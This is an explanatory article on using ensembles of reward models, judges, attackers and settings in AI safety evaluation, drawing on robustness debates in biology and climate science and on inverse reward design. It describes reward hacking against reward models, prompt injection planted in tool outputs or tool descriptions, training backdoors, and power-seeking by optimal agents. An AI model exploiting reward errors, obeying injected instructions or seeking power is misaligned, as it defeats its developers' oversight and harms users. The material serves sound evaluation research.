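# Ensembles of plausible reward models, threat models and settings in AI safety evaluation

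## What is an ensemble of plausible models?

In AI safety evaluation, an ensemble of plausible models is a set of alternative scorers, attackers or test conditions with which an evaluator repeats the same test. The test is usually a comparison, such as whether version B of a system is safer than version A. The evaluator sends requests to both versions, decides which responses count as harmful and compares the rates. This requires a scorer (anything that turns a response into a number or a verdict), an assumed attacker who writes the requests, and a configuration in which to run the systems. The evidence rarely supports only one choice of each, because several scorers may match human labels about equally well and nobody knows in advance who will attack. With an ensemble, the evaluator can check whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result.

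Rewording a judge's instructions can change how models rank on a safety benchmark. A judge is a language model that a tester prompts to classify another model's responses. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each one to the same set of responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, but it was always the highest of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under nine wordings, a higher rate under two, and the same rate under one. An evaluator who used only one of the two wordings that favored GLM-5 would have ranked it as safer than Sonnet. Sonnet was also grading its own responses, which is a separate concern.

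The assumed attacker can matter even more. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) planted an identical malicious instruction either in the text that a software tool returned to an AI agent or in the tool's description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the instruction was in the returned text and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

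Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models for robots and other physical systems understand risk, rescored five models with two other judges, and no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the choice among four judges changed a model's rate of appropriate responses by up to about 20 points. It is hard to know how much the choice matters without running the alternatives.

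### Reward functions, reward models, threat models and settings

A reward function is a rule that specifies what is wanted by assigning a number to outcomes or behaviours. "Minus one for each harmful response" is a crude example. Nobody can write down such a rule for most of what people want from an AI system, so developers estimate it with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human preferences to score the system's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its scores as absolute measurements. Two reward models can disagree simply because the data was limited, whereas two people can disagree about the reward function itself however much data they have.

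A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who or what could cause harm, by what means and along what path. The term comes from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says a threat model there typically covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. AI developers also use the term for entire pathways to catastrophe. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as identifying how different actors could use frontier AI to produce specific catastrophic outcomes. In either sense, an attack success rate means little without a threat model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker implants during training) and an adversarial patch that makes a system do its task badly. Success rates for the two can't be ranked against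 each other because they measure different risks.

A setting is the configuration in which the test runs, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the temperature (how random the model's word choices are), the maximum response length, and whether the model has tools.

### How a reward model learns, and what developers do with it

Training starts with pairs. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, and prefers one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores r into a probability that the person makes that choice:

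P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. This old method is still used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a family of reasoning models, took a 72-billion-parameter language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it this way for one pass through the preference data.

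The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the result. This is harmless for a single reward model, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that taking the lowest or median score in an ensemble is meaningless if each member learns a different constant. To fix this, the paper adds a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

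In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a trained reward model is used to train a language model, known as the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This loop often repeats for thousands of steps. Training also reinforces any response that the reward model overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without improving at what the score was meant to measure. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe how the reward model's score usually keeps climbing, while true quality climbs for a while and then often starts to fall.

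Developers usually restrain this with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. One samples responses from π and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under π₀. Training then maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from a fixed collection of responses, and the further the policy drifts, the less that collection may resemble what the reward model now has to score. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, derives the policy that maximises this expression: it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, a response that scores two points above another has its relative odds multiplied by about 7. With β = 0.5 the factor is about 55. So β controls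 how far the developer trusts the reward model. It does not correct any of the scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues note.

The penalty is also becoming less common in some kinds of training. Lambert reports that 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it. This is partly because much of the reward in newer training comes from programs that check answers, which are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

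Best-of-n has a similar effect without training the policy. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the scorer. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, where the bound is about 8.4. With that many candidates, the highest-scoring response may well be the one whose quality the scorer overestimates most.

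### The method and its uses

Write C for the claim and M for the ensemble. Each member m of M is a complete specification of the test: one scorer, one threat model, one setting. The evaluator checks C under every member and reports

M_C = { m in M : C holds under m }

together with the members that drop out. If M_C is all of M, the claim is robust relative to M, and only relative to M. If some members drop out, they are often the most useful part of the report, since they show what the claim depends on.

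A member of an ensemble is plausible if the available evidence does not rule it out and it is a sensible way to test the claim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model as a criterion for what counts as a successful attack, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Together these determine a true success probability, which the measured rate estimates using a judge as a proxy for the criterion. The paper's example of a bad criterion is "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety, so including it would not improve an ensemble. The paper's argument also implies that versions A and B have to face the same attacker, scorer and setting within each member. Otherwise, comparing A with B is meaningless even within a single member.

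Disagreement (the spread of the members' scores on one case) therefore means different things depending on what varies. If two judges apply the same criterion to the same response and reach opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, and averaging may be a reasonable way to reduce such errors. If two attackers get different success rates, both rates can be right, because a system can resist one attacker but not another. Averaging those rates involves an assumption about how often each attacker will appear.

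People build ensembles for three purposes, which place different demands on them. To estimate uncertainty, the evaluator treats wide disagreement among the members as a warning that the score is unreliable. This works to the extent that the members err in different ways. To get a cautious training signal, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the members' scores into one, such as taking the lowest. Coste and colleagues reason that as long as one member does not overrate a response, the policy gains nothing from having fooled the others. But because the policy trains against the ensemble, it can learn to exploit any shared error, meaning an error that all the members make on the same case.

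To stress-test a conclusion, an evaluator keeps the members separate instead of combining their results into a single number, and looks for a member under which the claim fails. One plausible failure is enough to narrow the claim, no matter how many other members support it. The two injection routes of Sakib and colleagues are a stress test with just two members. Five near-identical reward models would make a poor stress test, though they might be quite useful for smoothing out noise in training.

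### Parameter variation and structural variation

The five reward models in the standard ensemble of Coste and colleagues use the same training data and training options. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. This is parameter variation, in which the members have the same form and differ only in numbers or seeds. In structural variation, the members differ in form, in training data or in what they represent. An ensemble varies structurally if it combines a reward model with a prompted judge from another developer, or an attacker who can only send messages with one who can write tool descriptions. Allowing the same attacker 100 attempts instead of 10 is parameter variation.

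Changing a judge's structure doesn't always affect results more than rewording its instructions. In Zhang's experiment, judges that assessed a response as a whole gave an average harmful rate about three points higher than judges that assessed it claim by claim. Rewording the instructions within one such design moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 points, averaged over the six models.

Changing a seed can matter because many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, a problem called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with too many unknowns. If we know only that x + y = 10, then (5, 5) and (1, 9) are equally good solutions, but x − y is 0 for the first and −8 for the second. Eisenstein and colleagues found the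 same problem in 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out data.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by misleading training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink does predict the diagnosis in such data, so models retrained with different seeds would very likely rely on it too. Disagreement within an ensemble of these models can reveal underspecification, but it would not reveal their shared reliance on the ink.

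### A worked example with twelve cells

Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that version B of a system is safer than version A, using three reward models, two attackers and two settings. One attacker sends a single message, while the other keeps trying over many messages. The two settings are with and without tools. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Each reward model counts a response as harmful if it scores below a cut-off. The table shows invented percentages of harmful responses for each version.

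| Attacker and setting | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, no tools | A 10, B 6 | A 12, B 8 | A 9, B 5 |
| Single message, tools | A 14, B 10 | A 16, B 11 | A 12, B 9 |
| Many messages, no tools | A 20, B 15 | A 22, B 17 | A 18, B 14 |
| Many messages, tools | A 24, B 44 | A 26, B 48 | A 21, B 17 |

Version B does better by count, with a lower rate in ten of the twelve cells. The two versions have the same average rate, exactly 17%, because B's rate is slightly lower in those ten cells but much higher in the other two. Version A does better in the worst case, since its highest rate is 26% and B's is 48%.

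The average depends on weights that are easy to overlook. Weighting all cells equally assumes that persistent attackers working with tools account for a quarter of all use. If their true share is 10%, and the other three rows split the rest evenly, B is about 2.5 points safer on average. If their share is 40%, A is safer by the same margin. The worst case doesn't require estimating these shares, and it suits a situation in which attackers can choose their route and will find the weak one. But it depends entirely on one cell, and therefore on the reward model that produced that cell.

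Both failures are in the bottom row. The reward models there score the same responses from B, but two of them put the harmful share at 44% and 48% and the other puts it at 17%, so they can't all be right. The evaluator should have people read a sample of those responses before choosing among the three summaries. If reward models 1 and 2 are correct, the evaluator can claim only that B is safer except when it has tools and faces persistent attackers.

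B coming out safer in ten of the twelve cells also does not mean there is an 83% chance that B is safer, because the cells reuse the same three reward models. If those models learned from the same preference data, they may all miss the same kind of harm.

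## When does agreement among models count as evidence?

Biologists and climate scientists faced the problem of shared errors long before AI evaluators did, and people have argued since the 1960s about how strongly agreement among imperfect models supports a conclusion. The debate concerns robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether several models that simplify the world in different ways give the same result. Climate scientists have also measured how similar their models are, so their field is a good place to test the arguments.

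### Levins's robust theorems

The idea that agreement among models can count as evidence comes from *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, so biologists simplify. They then can't easily tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If the models lead to similar results, the shared result is what he called a robust theorem.

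Levins's example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, meaning that they tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models has two distinct habitats and gives every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. Another has a continuous range of environments and fixes only the area under the curve. Both calculate the best possible population and ignore genetics, so he added a model with one gene in two variants to check whether inheritance would block the result. This model also supported the claim, provided the environments differed enough.

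He also gave an example of a theorem that isn't robust, and it is the more instructive of the two. In the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = r·x·(K − x)/K

x is the population, r its growth rate and K the level that the environment can support. One can derive from this that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist, Leigh, had derived the same result from a quite different model, with many predators and prey. So two models agreed. But Levins traced both results to a common feature: a high r speeds up the crash when the population is above K, which nobody had intended r to mean. Adding a term −px for outside predation reverses the result, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The agreement came from a shared artefact, and Levins found it by examining the equations. Counting models would not have revealed it.

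### Is agreement evidence at all?

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) objects that inferring a result from agreement among models involves no data. If biologists knew that one model in the set was true, anything that all the models implied would also be true. But idealised models are all false in some respect, and it isn't obvious why agreement among false models should be evidence about the world. It is also unclear what it means for the models to be "independent". They can't be logically independent, since a model in which prey can hide contradicts one in which they can't.

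The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 with a more modest account, in which a robust theorem is a conditional. If a system has the core structure that all the models share, then the result follows, other things being equal. Observation is still needed to determine whether a real system has that structure. A standard example is the Volterra principle, which states that a poison that harms both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators. Modellers derived it first for prey that can't take cover and then for prey that can, so it doesn't depend on whether prey can take cover.

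Whether agreement among models counts as evidence is still disputed. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that "this model implies this result" is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner learns nothing from being told that another model implies the same result. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. They don't know in advance which assumptions the result depends on, and each one they can drop without losing the result makes it more likely that the result comes from the models' shared core. But Lehtinen concedes that the resulting confirmation "may never be very strong", and that it bears on the real world only through separate empirical evidence for parts of the models.

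How much evidence agreement among models provides also depends on whether the assumption varied between them was in doubt. Retraining a reward model with a new random seed, for example, does little to address a worry about the preference data.

### Parker's three routes from agreement to a conclusion

*When Climate Models Agree* (Parker, 2011) found that climate scientists were not in a position to draw any of three conclusions that agreement among their models might suggest. Suppose two dozen models all show more than 2°C of warming between the 1890s and the 2090s under some emissions scenario. Nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2090s, so it is tempting to rely on the models' agreement instead.

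The most ambitious conclusion to draw from agreement among models is that their shared forecast is likely to be true. This would follow if the ensemble probably contained at least one model adequate to the question, because the other models would all be giving the same answer as that one. How scientists built the ensemble, or how it has performed in the past, could give a reason to believe this. But climate ensembles consist of whatever models institutions contribute, nobody knows how far the range of plausible models extends, and there is no long record of century-scale forecasts to score.

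A weaker conclusion is that agreement should significantly raise confidence. Parker considered three arguments for this. The first is Bayesian, and requires agreement to be clearly more probable if the forecast is true than if it is false. The second treats the models as a sample. The third uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that voters who are each right more than half the time, and who err independently, are more reliable as a majority than alone. For example, if five such voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But climate models' errors aren't independent, because the models omit some of the same processes and idealise others in the same way.

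The remaining possibility is that agreement makes an existing claim to have evidence more secure, so that it would survive if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. A second model can provide this backup only if it doesn't rely on the same assumption.

None of this shows that agreement is worthless. Parker's position is that the evidential value of these results is largely unknown.

### A small chance of duplication

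How strongly agreement among models counts as evidence depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose five models all answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this outcome if the true answer is yes, divided by its probability if the true answer is no. For one model it is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For five independent models it is 4⁵ = 1,024, but for five copies of one model it is still 4.

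Now suppose the evaluator thinks the models are probably independent but allows a 10% chance that they are identical:

(0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 18

Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1,024 gives 99.9% confidence in "yes", a ratio of 18 gives about 95%, and a ratio of 4 gives 80%. The 10% chance that the models are copies has such a large effect because it accounts for almost all unanimous errors. Five independent models are all wrong in only one case in 3,125, while five copies are all wrong in one case in five.

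Beyond four models, adding more that agree weakens the evidence. The ratio falls from about 21 with four models to 18 with five, 9 with ten and 4.5 with twenty. Twenty independent models of this quality would all find the right answer only about 1% of the time, so when twenty agree, duplication is the more likely explanation. A four-to-one vote among five models is stronger evidence than a unanimous one, with a ratio of 64, because the dissenting vote shows that the models aren't copies. Real models fall between fully independent and identical, so these figures are only illustrative. But Stegenga and Menon (2017) also found that several lines of evidence can jointly support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone, even when they meet a common standard of independence.

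### Two defences of agreement

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that critics ask for too much independence. The joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios times a similarity term, which shrinks when the hypothesis being false would explain the clustering of the results better than its being true. Agreement still supports the hypothesis as long as the penalty from this term is smaller than the product. In the example above, the product is 1,024 and the penalty is a factor of about 55. Agreement would count against a hypothesis only if the models were more prone to agree on falsehoods than on truths, and Dethier sees no reason to think that climate models are that bad. Where scientists can check, models that get a prediction wrong tend to do so in different ways.

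Dethier's own toy case has ten weak models, each only 1.5 times as likely to support the hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying the ten ratios gives about 58. Dividing by a penalty of five still leaves about 12, enough to move someone from even odds to over 90%. Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic if anything, but they aren't pessimistic about duplication. Suppose each model supports the hypothesis 60% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false, and there is again a 10% chance that all ten are identical. The combined ratio is then about 1.6, compared with 1.5 for a single model. Dethier seems right that agreement usually counts for something, but how much depends on the penalty, which can't be determined from the agreement alone.

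Dethier blames a different weakness for the disappointing results in climate science. Researchers there often want to choose between overlapping answers, such as ranges for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. If every model gives a figure between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, so agreement can't favour either range. In a safety evaluation, agreement can help answer whether B is safer than A, because the possible answers exclude each other. But if every member of an ensemble estimates B's harmful-response rate at below 20%, every estimate is also below 30%. To choose between those bounds, the evaluator needs to look at how the estimates are distributed.

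Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a different kind of robustness, in which agreement among models is only part of the support for a conclusion. The models share a causal core, in this case how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. There is separate evidence for that core and for many of the assumptions that vary between models. In one comparison, 14 climate models that included greenhouse gases produced late-twentieth-century warming across 58 simulations, in line with thermometer records. Lehtinen adds that control runs without the carbon dioxide forcing typically fail to reproduce the observed rise of about 1°C.

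Lloyd is mainly concerned with explaining past warming, so her argument doesn't contradict Parker's. But it suggests that when reward models agree, evaluators should look for evidence of what the models are responding to. The skin-cancer classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues describe would also have a common core, which would be their reliance on surgical ink.

### Choosing models that could break the agreement

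The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has proposed that a new test adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) illustrates this with the jittery motion of pollen grains in water. One early explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Inorganic particles turned out to move in the same way, which ruled out a sexual drive but not molecular collisions.

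Harris doubts that this carries over to most ensembles of models. If several epidemiological models show an intervention eradicating a disease, the intervention's real-world success can't by itself explain their outputs. The explanation must also assume that the models are adequate to the question, which is the point in dispute. Dethier (2022) disagrees, holding in *The Unity of Robustness* that the support agreement provides depends on the same factors for models as for experiments.

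Schupbach's proposal is useful for choosing ensemble members, whichever account is right. If three AI judges from one developer agree, they may do so because they share training data. A fourth judge from the same developer wouldn't rule out that explanation, but one from another developer, trained on different data, could.

### How climate scientists measure dependence

Climate research groups share literature, ideas about how to represent physical processes, evaluation data and even sections of code (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*). The models' output reflects this sharing. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied, and found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and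 successive versions of one model. Abramowitz and colleagues also report that Boé found two models' results were measurably closer when they shared even one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice.

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how many independent models would carry as much information as 24 correlated climate models. Based on the models' simulations of twentieth-century climate, this effective number was much smaller than 24. Each added model brought less new information than the one before. Similarities between models from the same centre explained only part of this, because models across the whole ensemble were similar. Evaluators can also estimate the effective number for AI judges.

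All climate models should agree where observations settle how a process works, and Abramowitz and colleagues would not count a shared use of the basic equations of fluid flow as dependence. The concern is whether models err together, so some researchers compare errors instead of outputs. But measured errors can be correlated even when the models are independent. Suppose two independent models and the observations all vary randomly to the same degree around the same true average. The two models' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, because both are measured against the same observations. Noisy human labels would make independent AI judges look correlated in the same way.

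### Remedies and their limits

Giving more weight to accurate models can backfire. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Herger in which choosing models for performance alone, without regard to dependence, could give a worse average than choosing at random. For general use, they recommend generally taking one model from each institution, but leaving out near-copies submitted by different institutions and keeping several models from one institution if they really differ. They warn that this will work less well as institutions copy more from each other.

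Climate researchers also insist on testing any scheme for weighting or selecting models on data that played no part in designing it. In a model-as-truth test, they remove one model and treat its output as if it were the real climate. They weight or select the remaining models using only data from the historical period, check how well the result predicts the removed model's output for the twenty-first century, and repeat this with each model in turn. In Herger's tests, ensembles selected to match average historical temperatures also did well on the future period, but ensembles selected to match the historical temperature trend did not.

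Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the model that stands in for the truth has any bias that all the models share. The same limit would apply if an evaluator held out one reward model and predicted its scores from the others. The more errors the reward models had in common, the better the predictions would look.

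## What follows when many reward functions fit the evidence?

The climate ensembles in the previous section consist of whatever models research groups happened to build. Researchers can sometimes assemble reward functions more systematically, by writing down a large space of candidates and calculating how well each one fits what the designer has revealed. Usually many candidates fit. Some researchers use this ensemble to plan cautiously, so that a robot performs acceptably under every candidate in it. Others look for behaviour that scores well under most reward functions, and use it to predict what future AI systems will do.

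### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later comes across lava, which she never considered. Her reward function gives lava no penalty, or an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into it.

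Inverse reward design treats the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about the intended reward function. It assumes that Alice wrote a proxy that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in that environment explain her proxy equally well, even if they assign different rewards to lava.

The method uses linear rewards. A path's features φ might be the number of cells of each terrain that it crosses, and its reward is w·φ, where w lists the points per cell. The robot first works out how it would behave in the design environment if it followed Alice's proxy, and records the average features φ̃ of that behaviour. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes this proxy is

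P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

So the better the resulting behaviour is by Alice's own standards, the more likely she is to write the proxy. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to one. β is unrelated to the KL penalty's β and measures her skill. At zero she writes proxies at random, and at very high values she always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate in light of the proxy:

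P(w | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | w) · P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, or how plausible w was before seeing the evidence. The posterior is an ensemble of reward functions, each with a probability.

Calculating Z(w) exactly takes too much computation when the space of proxies is large, because every proxy requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample of proxies or use a shortcut, in which the robot treats the behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times and infers her weights from those demonstrations.

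### A terrain missing from the design map

Suppose Alice's design map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over three cells of grass. Each dirt cell subtracts 1 point, and each grass cell subtracts 3 points under one candidate reward function and 1 point under the other. Alice can write a proxy that leads to the dirt route or one that leads to the grass route, and she writes the first. If grass subtracts 3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −9, so with β = 1 she writes this proxy with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), or about 95%. If grass subtracts 1, the routes are worth −6 and −3, and the probability is about 5%. If the robot starts from even odds, it should now be about 95% confident that grass subtracts 3.

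The candidates also differ in their lava weight, which is −10, 0 or +10 points per cell. Neither route in the design map crosses lava, so the formula always multiplies this weight by zero. All three values therefore make Alice's proxy equally probable, and each keeps its prior probability, which we can set at a third.

Now the robot has to choose between a short route over two cells of dirt and two of lava, and a long route over eight cells of dirt.

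| Points per lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | +18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −22 | −8 |

A planner that maximises average reward drives through the lava, just as it would if the lava weight were known to be 0, so representing the uncertainty doesn't change its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which samples candidate reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst case, in this example the long route.

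### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often the risk-averse robot entered a lava cell with how often a robot that followed the proxy literally did.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the risk-averse robot reliably avoided lava. Another version modelled reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors. They always agreed on the design map, so the robot could not infer from Alice's proxy which one she meant it to rely on. Lava, however, looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The risk-averse robot tended to head for targets on which both sensors agreed.

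The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When Alice's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, the results were similar to those in the simple versions. When it came from a classifier that sorted cells into those three terrains, every method did much worse. The classifier has to assign each lava cell to one of the three, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one a target. This result matters more than the successes for present-day systems, because the rewards in those systems usually depend on how a neural network classifies or interprets the input.

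### Why the baseline matters

Worst-case planning has the same weakness as taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models. Adding a different constant to each candidate reward function can change which path the planner chooses, though it doesn't change which path has the best average reward across the candidates.

In the lava example, suppose we measure rewards relative to the short route. The short route scores 0 under every candidate. The long route scores +14 if lava is worth −10, −6 if it is worth 0, and −26 if it is worth +10. Its worst case is −26, so the cautious planner takes the short route through the lava. If we measure relative to the long route instead, the short route's worst case is −14 and the planner takes the long route. The evidence and the candidates are the same in both cases. Whichever option is the baseline wins unless another option beats it under every candidate.

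Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. One gives the starting position a reward of zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in the design environment. The third compares each path with all other available paths. The design-environment baseline worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the design and test maps, and they expect the right choice to vary by situation. The design-environment baseline contains no lava, so uncertainty about lava counts against any route that crosses it. Choosing a baseline means deciding what is safe by default, and standing still is a reasonable default for a robot on a lawn but not for a car on a motorway.

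Caution can also sacrifice reward, even with a sensible baseline. If the unfamiliar terrain is actually worth +10 per cell, the detour loses 26 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose which questions to ask a reward designer. In its example, Alice is designing a flight-shopping assistant. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picks one. The active method then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight.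 Neither is the flight she wants, but by choosing the second she reveals that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

Ordinary inverse reward design only learns which proxy is best, so ten possible proxies allow ten possible answers. Comparing them two at a time can reveal a complete ranking, of which there are more than 3.6 million. To choose a question, the method estimates how much the answer will reveal about the true reward:

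expected gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. The second discounts questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice would be close to guessing.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a navigation task. After as few as five questions, small questions chosen at random led to better performance in new environments than repeated rounds of ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions did better still. But the answers came from a simulated designer whose errors followed the model the method assumes, so real designers' answers might well be less informative. The posterior can also become quite confident but wrong, as it did when the true reward was quadratic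 and all the candidates were linear, and performance in new environments was then still poor.

If the design environment contains no lava, questions about that environment can't reveal the value of lava. The answers would be the same whatever that value is, so the expected gain from asking is zero. The remedy is to use more environments.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward function for each environment and treated all of them as evidence about one true reward. In studies with grid maps and a robot arm, people spent 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote a single reward for all the environments. In new environments, the value lost relative to the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% lower. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.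 In the grid-map study, though, participants saw the desired path and only had to find a reward function that produced it, so the study did not test Alice's difficulty, which was that lava had not occurred to her.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) groups the environments that the robot meets in use into batches and asks the designer the same question in each environment of a batch. The posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. In Liampas's simulations, asking about a single environment gave near-optimal performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the batch sizes, and needed about 40 when new features kept appearing. This solves the lava problem only once the robot has encountered lava, so the robot has to be cautious until then.

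Liampas compared worst-case planning with a planner that scores each cell by its average reward minus its variance across the candidate reward functions. The variance planner gave the best balance of reward and certainty. When the cautious robot was still very uncertain about the reward, it had about half the variance of a robot that maximised average reward, but it also got much less reward, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

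Subtracting the variance from the average reward can make a planner reject a route that scores best under every candidate reward function. Suppose the candidates assign 5, 15 or 25 points to each cell of an unfamiliar terrain. The average is 15 and the variance about 67, so the planner scores each cell at −52 and takes a detour instead of the short route across the terrain. A worst-case planner would take the short route, because it would count each cell as worth at least 5.

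### What holds for most reward functions

When the same action is best under nearly all the candidate reward functions, evaluators may be able to predict behaviour without knowing which candidate is right. The best-known prediction of this kind, called instrumental convergence, is that AI systems with very different goals will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible. The power of a state s is then roughly how well an optimal agent can do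 from there, averaged over reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect under R, starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose the better of two states and stay there, the state it chooses from has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

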